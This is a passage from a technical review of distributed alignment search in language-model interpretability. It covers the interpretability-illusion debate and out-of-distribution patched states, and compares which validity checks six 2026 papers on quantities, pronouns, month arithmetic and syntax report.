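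In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that there is no reason to expect natural variation in a hidden state to avoid directions that later layers ignore. A good direction may therefore have a disconnected part, and a test that removes this part may penalise the direction unfairly.

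Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the three-unit network. The third unit is clearly the right explanation, yet they calculate that removing its disconnected part changes the output from 5 to 1.8. But their calculation leaves the remaining part at less than unit length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling it to unit length. Wu and colleagues state that this rescaling would make the problem worse, but it returns the output to 5.

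The toy network still partly supports their broader objection. Its output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, so the illusory direction and the third unit have the same remaining part after rescaling, and both pass the test. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP passes on hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original prompts right. They warn that a percentage drop in logit difference can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the drop is about 50%. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't apply to these prompts, where GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A drop of 46.7% would reduce that to about 6 or 7 to 1, which is a substantial change even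 if few answers switch. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often carry the same signal, so three patches of this strength together would normally change the answer.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In their own replication, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that inputs do not normally activate is part of the network's causal structure. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as "latent causal structure". That is reasonable for describing what the network could be made to do, but the near-zero effect of swapping the whole MLP activation is more relevant to how the network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

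We cannot detect every illusion of this kind by comparing a subspace swap with a whole-state swap. In the toy network, the illusory swap has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. In GPT-2, swapping along the residual direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues tested that direction further and judged it highly faithful to the network's computation.

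### States that the network never produces

A swapped state can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with states that fill a circle of radius r. If the source is at the far right of the circle and the base is at the top, taking the horizontal coordinate from the source and the vertical one from the base gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found such shifts in practice with Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and differences between class averages.

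An unusual state can be harmless, for example when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the unfamiliar value has the right sign. But an unusual state can also activate a unit that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between classes A and B to a B state produces the answer A. For one of the two B states, the entire effect comes from a unit that stays at zero for every natural A and B state. This intervention involved no training, so avoiding DAS does not guarantee that an intervention uses the normal pathway.

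The same patch can have further effects in another context. In an extended version of this network, a context value between 0.75 and 1 produced a third answer, C, but only when the state was patched. A test set without this context would not reveal the problem.

Grant and colleagues try to keep swapped states closer to natural ones by changing the training objective. They take the causal model's variable values after the swap and average the natural states that have those values. If $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is this average and $h'$ is the swapped state, the loss is

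$$\tfrac12\lVert h' - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced this loss for comparing two neural systems when experimenters cannot intervene on one of them, as is often true of a brain. Grant and colleagues later added it to the cross-entropy loss in the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. With a small weight, it brought the swapped states closer to the natural distribution without lowering IIA.

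On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used a modified version of the loss on its own. This reduced the distance between the natural and swapped distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. A learned swap never moves the state further than whole-state patching does, so it can use an unusual pathway without an unusually large change.

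Bao and colleagues (2026) change the target differently. Their method, CDAS, keeps the DAS swap but trains it to match the source run's whole next-token distribution. This removes the incentive to make the output more certain than the source run's, which explains why CDAS came so close to the total effect in the comparison of objectives. But the target is still the output of the complete source run, regardless of what the site contributes. In the maps of Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS had an effect at 3,720 of the 4,630 cells where whole-state patching showed none, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. So matching a realistic output does not ensure that the swap uses a site as the network does.

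### Limits of the whole-state reference

The comparison measures the size of an effect but gives little information about the direction that produced it. In the two-number example with the gradient (1, 1), swapping along the gradient and swapping along the variable both have an effect of exactly 1, so a learned effect that matches the effect of swapping the whole state could come from either direction. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs other evidence, such as tests on new contexts or tests of what the direction does in later layers.

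Whole-state patching can also misrepresent normal behaviour. The copied state is natural, but other positions in the run still reflect the base input. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, copying the states at the adjective and verb produced about 120% of the total effect at two layers. Whole-state patching may also show no effect at a site that matters only together with several others. Tanyel and Ayvaz's more generous reference adds only one other region, so it may miss such a site too. Their results inside the network cover only rank 1, mostly in models with up to a billion parameters.

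The comparison is least suitable when the causal model has several variables, because whole-state patching replaces all of them. On hierarchical equality, RAVEL and MIB, a good subspace should therefore score higher than whole-state patching on many input pairs, because it separates the target variable from the others.

An experimenter can still use the whole-state swap as a reference on pairs that differ only in the variable of interest. In hierarchical equality, the base and source would have the same right-hand objects and different left-hand ones. Copying the whole state should then produce the counterfactual label, and it is again informative if the subspace scores higher than the swap. The experimenter can't use these pairs to check whether the subspace leaves the right-hand equality unchanged, so the experiment also needs pairs in which both equalities differ.

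## Which checks papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Much of the evidence on these checks comes from studies of DAS itself. Other researchers use DAS as a tool to support a claim about how a particular language model works, and they differ widely in which checks they run. Six hand-picked papers from 2026 show the range. Three concern syntax, two of those three share authors, and an inventor of DAS co-wrote one of the others, so counts over the six don't describe the field as a whole.

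Three of them deal with quantities, dates and pronouns respectively. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) is about how a model decides whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is about how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* is about whether a model keeps using the pronoun a text has given a person.

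The syntax papers all involve words that depend on each other at a distance. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compares sentences such as "I know what she looked down and saw", which people accept, with sentences such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", which they mostly reject. Linguists call the second kind a syntactic island. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) tracks when during training a small model learns filler-gap dependencies, the links between a fronted word such as "who" and the empty place it leaves after the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction found in one language also controls the same construction in others.

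### The six papers side by side

| | Quantities | Pronouns | Months, days and hours | Islands | Filler-gap learning | Fifteen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models searched | Six, 4B to 32B | Six, 1B to 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2, Pythia 410M, Qwen2 0.5B | GPT-2-sized, 100M words of training | Four, 1B to 3.4B |
| Metric | IIA | IIA | IIA | Log odds ratio minus control | Log odds ratio | Log odds ratio |
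| Held out | 1,000 examples | 20% of the data | 512 pairs; other tasks | 100 pairs; new phrases | New sentences; another construction | 100 pairs; other languages |
| Rank | Swept, 256 to 2,048 in total | Learned | Swept, 1 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seeds and intervals | 3 seeds, bootstrap intervals | Not reported | None with the DAS results | 5 seeds | At least 6 seeds, standard errors | No seeds in main text |
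| Untrained network | Not reported | Not reported | None with the DAS results | Not reported | Earliest checkpoint only | None in main text |
| Control labels | Not reported | Not reported | None with the DAS results | Flipped answers, retrained | None in main text | Irrelevant words, not retrained |
| Rival causal model | Three | Three mechanisms compared | Modular or ordinary addition | Not reported | None in main text | None in main text |
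| Isolation | Built into the labels | Not reported | Built into the labels | Not reported | None in main text | None in main text |
| Whole-state or random baseline | Random rotation | Not reported for IIA | Whole state | Not reported | None in main text | None in main text |

All six papers score the subspace on held-out pairs, three with IIA and three with the log odds ratio. Three fix the rank at 1, two sweep it and one learns it. Three report results from several seeds, and three compare rival causal models. Two have labels that test isolation, and two include a whole-state or random baseline. One retrains DAS on control labels. None reports running DAS on a network with random weights.

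Four of the papers also choose the layer or rank that scores best on the test pairs. The resulting inflation in scores is probably small compared with the effects these papers report, but it matters when they compare mechanisms or constructions.

### Many checks: comparing quantities

Sasaki and colleagues asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models were almost always right when the quantities were far apart, but only about three quarters of their answers were right when the two were nearly equal. If $r$ is a numeral and $s$ the size of its unit, the left quantity is larger when the following sum is positive:

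$$(\log r_1 + \log s_1) - (\log r_2 + \log s_2) = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

The two sides suggest different algorithms. A model could convert both quantities to a common scale and then compare them, as on the left, or compare the numerals and the units separately and then combine the results, as on the right. Both algorithms always give the correct answer, so only interventions can distinguish them.

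Each intervention took one variable from one source input and the other variable from a second source input. Suppose the sources are "300 cm or 2 km" and "4 km or 7 m". Under the first algorithm, the left quantity is 300 cm and the right quantity is 7 m, so the label is "right". Under the second algorithm, the numerals 300 and 2 come from the first source and the units km and m come from the second. Both favour the left, so the label is "left". Neither label depends on the base input. A subspace for the numeral difference also fails if it carries its source's units, so the labels test isolation without a separate experiment.

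The hypotheses produce different mixes of easy and hard pairs, so Sasaki and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs matched across hypotheses. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, averaged over three layers.

| Intermediate variables | IIA |
|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 0.891 |
| Left quantity and right quantity on a common scale | 0.808 |
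| Numeral difference and the two separate units | 0.805 |
| Both numerals and both units, all separate | 0.777 |

The 0.083 gap between the first two rows is larger than the variation between seeds, whose results ranged from 0.917 to 0.955 at the layer where they differed most. Exchanging the two source inputs while keeping the learned rotation reduced IIA to chance (0.5), as did using a random rotation. The exchange is a useful control because it takes little compute and shows that the two subspaces have different roles.

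The sweep over rank is less informative because it starts at 128 dimensions for each variable, although each variable is a single number. At the main setting, two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional state have about 1.8 million free parameters for 20,000 training examples. The held-out score rules out plain memorisation, but the sweep does not show that either difference has a compact representation.

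The choice of site may also favour the winning hypothesis. Sasaki and colleagues mapped IIA over all token positions for the numeral and unit differences, found the strongest effects at the last token of the second unit, and compared the rival hypotheses there. But a model that converts first could store the left quantity at that quantity's tokens and retrieve it when needed, so swapping the state at the end of the second quantity would not replace the left quantity. Mapping IIA over all token positions for each hypothesis would make the comparison fairer.

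The DAS result also supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. The labels come from adding the exact numeral difference to the exact unit difference, which is a correct algorithm, not a heuristic. The evidence for heuristics comes from a separate regression on the model's preferences. Which numeral and which unit was larger explained 44% of the variation that the correct margin left unexplained, while the exact differences explained 7%. To test for heuristics with DAS, the experimenters could compute labels from those coarse comparisons and examine the pairs where these labels differ from the exact-sum labels.

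### Few checks: pronouns

In a typical example from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, a technician is introduced as "they", a customer is then called "she", and the model has to fill in a pronoun for the technician. The model should answer "they" if it binds the pronoun to the person, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it relies on stereotypes about technicians. The researchers ran Boundless DAS for each mechanism and concluded that all three exist as subspaces. After full training, IIA ranged from 0.25 to 1.00, depending on the model, mechanism and dataset.

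Scores like these need a trivial baseline, which the paper lacks. The stereotype labels come from a list of each model's preferred pronoun for each occupation. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that pronoun is "he" for every occupation, so the variable has only one value and swapping it cannot change anything. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is "he" for almost every occupation. The stereotype subspace in Qwen scored 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00 on the three datasets, higher than either of the other mechanisms, but an intervention that made the model always answer "he" would have scored about as high.

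The recency labels raise a similar doubt. In two of the paper's three printed examples, the recency answer listed for the source input is the customer's pronoun from the base input, a pronoun that does not appear in the source. If the full datasets follow these examples, an intervention that does nothing would count as a success whenever the model was already repeating the latest pronoun. Reporting the score of such an intervention would settle this.

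The paper also doesn't report the learned ranks, although Boundless DAS produces them, or any repeated seeds. The group-binding subspace for OLMo 2 7B is listed at layer 14 in one table and layer 8 in another.

One check narrows the claim of three separable subspaces. The researchers froze each learned rotation and tested it on all three datasets, each of which separates one mechanism from the other two. In Gemma 2 9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the dataset meant to isolate recency and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others, so it clearly differs from the other two rotations. But the binding and stereotype rotations tended to score high and low on the same datasets. In OLMo 2 13B, where both were trained at layer 10, they scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.80 for binding and 0.54, 0.61 and 0.82 for stereotype. The researchers describe these two as "one overlapping subspace", yet their conclusion still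 counts three separable subspaces, while the transfer results support only two. A natural next step would be to measure the overlap between the binding and stereotype subspaces directly, at a layer where both were trained.

The paper also combines the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the distribution over pronouns. The similarity between the predicted and measured distributions was 0.915 to 0.995. This agreement does little to validate the subspaces, because the measurements came from copying whole states and used no learned rotation. Even a poor predictor can also score high on this similarity measure. The binding term alone typically scored about 0.89, although the researchers found that binding contributed little.

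### A transfer test that decided the algorithm

Language models represent the months as points on a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the models do not answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around this circle, which would amount to addition modulo 12. Ordinary DAS scores could not have revealed this.

They searched the last token's state for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month succeeded on 93.4% of test pairs and swapping the number of months on 97.5%. Just after it, these swaps succeeded much less often, and swapping a subspace for the answer succeeded on 85.2%. The model therefore seems to combine its two inputs in that MLP. But these swaps can't show whether the model adds modulo 12 or computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, because both methods give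 the same answer after every swap.

To test whether the model had already reduced 14 to 2, Feucht and colleagues copied the state from a question about months into a plain sum such as "3 + 5 =", using the combined answer subspaces of the two tasks. If it had, the intervention should not be able to recover the 14. In more than 60% of cases, the model output the full sum or the sum plus 100. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. Copying in the other direction, from sums to dates and times, gave the converted answer at least 40% of the time.

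This is much stronger evidence than the scores within each task, because DAS trained each subspace on one task only and was never rewarded for making a month question produce a number. The result also explains some of the model's mistakes. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transferred state still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so in those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

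The scores within each task are weaker evidence than they look, especially for weekdays. The model correctly answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions. Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from those 70 questions and set 512 of them aside for testing. Each question therefore appears in about a hundred training pairs, and the test pairs contain essentially no new questions. Only 4,900 ordered pairs are possible, so if the draw allowed repeats, about half of the test pairs were also training pairs. Feucht and colleagues also chose the rank with the highest test IIA, which was usually the largest rank.

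The weekday transfer needed an adjustment as well. Sums recovered from weekday questions were four too high when Monday counted as 1, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 when they copied from sums to weekdays. This predicted the model's behaviour reasonably well, but a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is "messy" and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The evidence for ordinary addition is therefore stronger for months and hours than for weekdays.

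Feucht and colleagues used whole-state patching to find the right token, not as a ceiling for DAS. Copying the entire state at layer 15 transferred the number of days in 81% of weekday pairs, because the number reached the last token before the starting day did. No layer allowed the starting day to be transferred alone this way, because once it arrived the state held both, and separating them required a learned subspace.

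### What the syntax papers keep from CausalGym

The three syntax papers follow CausalGym closely. They generate sentences from templates in its style, train one direction at each layer and position, and measure the log odds ratio. But none of their main texts reports CausalGym's full control task, which retrains DAS to produce irrelevant words.

Boguraev and colleagues also use irrelevant words, but without retraining. They take a direction that DAS trained to switch between "is" and "are", and check whether it also switches between "dog" and "run". It should not, and its effect on the irrelevant words was much weaker than on the right verbs. But this test is easy to pass. For small shifts, a swap changes the odds between two words only if its direction has a component along the gradient of those odds, and for irrelevant words that component will usually be tiny. A direction that DAS found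 in a random network would pass for the same reason. The control shows that the direction is specific to certain answers, but not how much the search could achieve without a mechanism.

Their main experiment is more convincing. A direction trained on English number agreement also shifted the model towards the right verb in other languages (in Italian, "è" or "sono"), significantly more than in the controls. A random network is unlikely to link an English verb with its Italian counterpart, so the transfer suggests that later layers of the trained models use a partly shared direction for number. Transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, at all nine sentence positions that the researchers analysed. It also occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared word pieces are unlikely to explain all of it.

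Boguraev and Mahowald do retrain DAS for their control, on the same pairs with flipped labels, and subtract its effect from the real one. This seems to mean that the control direction has to make the source's answer less likely. The small-shift approximation suggests that this is a better control than it may appear. With $g$ and $\delta$ as before, the best effect for the real labels minus the best effect for the flipped ones is

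$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert + g\cdot\delta\right) - \tfrac12\left(\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert - g\cdot\delta\right) = g\cdot\delta,$$

which is the effect of copying the whole state. Subtracting the control would therefore remove the excess that comes from the search. This holds only if the control is scored against its own flipped labels. Scored against the original labels, its effect would be negative, and subtracting it would add to the excess. The paper's description fits either reading.

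The distinction matters because one of the sites Boguraev and Mahowald test is the MLP's activations, where Makelov and colleagues found a DAS effect without a matching effect from patching the whole activation. Boguraev and Mahowald infer from their scores that attention moves information between positions and that MLPs process it. Patching the whole activation would show directly whether the MLPs contribute as much as the scores suggest.

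Boguraev and Mahowald's study of islands has a more serious gap, which is that a rival variable could explain the result. They trained DAS to turn rejected sentences into accepted ones, using eight phrases of each kind, and tested it on phrases left out of training. The first verb lacks a direct object in every accepted phrase ("looked down", "went home", "woke up") and has one in every rejected phrase ("baked cookies", "read a magazine", "played soccer"). A direction that encoded only whether the first verb has an object would therefore get the same labels on every training and test pair. Boguraev and Mahowald say that they cannot rule out surface correlates such as transitivity. They also found that the positions of all 33 phrases along the direction, including the intermediate ones, correlated with the model's preferences. Computing that correlation separately for phrases with and without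 an object would show whether the direction tracks anything besides transitivity.

Desai and Nair include no control labels in their main text and interpret their scores with thresholds based on CausalGym's results. They treat log odds ratios of 3 to 6 as moderate and anything above 8 as strong. On this scale, scores on CausalGym's control task would be close to strong, since DAS shifted the log odds of "dog" and "give" by at least 7.47 on average in the largest Pythia model.

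Their conclusion depends on that scale. For questions with "who" or "what", the effect rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens of training to 3 after ten million and 10.6 after a hundred million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies by about 18 months, when they have heard far less language, so Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs much more input than a child does. But a log odds ratio also grows as a model becomes more confident in its answers. If replacing the entire input at ten million tokens also changed the log odds by about 3, the direction would already account for the whole effect. Dividing each DAS effect by the whole-state effect at the same checkpoint would distinguish a weak mechanism from an unconfident model.

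The earliest checkpoint is a rough substitute for an untrained network. Its score of only 0.8 suggests that the size of the hidden state alone does not explain the later scores. Of the six papers, this one comes closest to testing what DAS can do without a learned mechanism.

### Why checks are missing

Limited compute is sometimes an obstacle to running these checks. The researchers who studied pronouns used about 150 GPU hours and considered a full DAS search infeasible on models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. But limited compute is a poor explanation for missing checks on small models. Boguraev and Mahowald report that training every direction in GPT-2 takes 20 to 25 minutes per seed on a single GPU, and evaluation takes about 45 minutes. Repeating one of their experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights and five seeds would take about six hours.

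The available test material can also make a control impossible. Boguraev and colleagues tested whether their directions worked with new grammatical continuations, but could not do this for pronoun gender because they found no suitable alternatives that worked across languages. The researchers also could not build one dataset for the pronoun task that separated all three mechanisms, because English has only three common singular pronouns that are single tokens.

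Some papers omit a check because their claims depend less on it. Sasaki and colleagues say that their findings compare the hypotheses they tested and do not identify the full mechanism. For such a comparison, rival causal models matter more than an untrained network. An untrained network would still help, because some variables may be easier than others to impose on any network. If the numeral and unit differences also scored higher than the other hypotheses on random weights, part of the 0.083 gap would come from the search.

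None of the three syntax papers reports whole-state patching in its main text, although it suits their data, where the target is always the source's answer. The omission matters most for their maps of where information travels, because without this comparison readers cannot tell whether the maps include places that the models barely use. Boguraev and Mahowald infer from such a map that GPT-2 relies more on the early words of a phrase than the other two models do. Boguraev and colleagues describe information moving from early positions to later ones as it passes through the layers.
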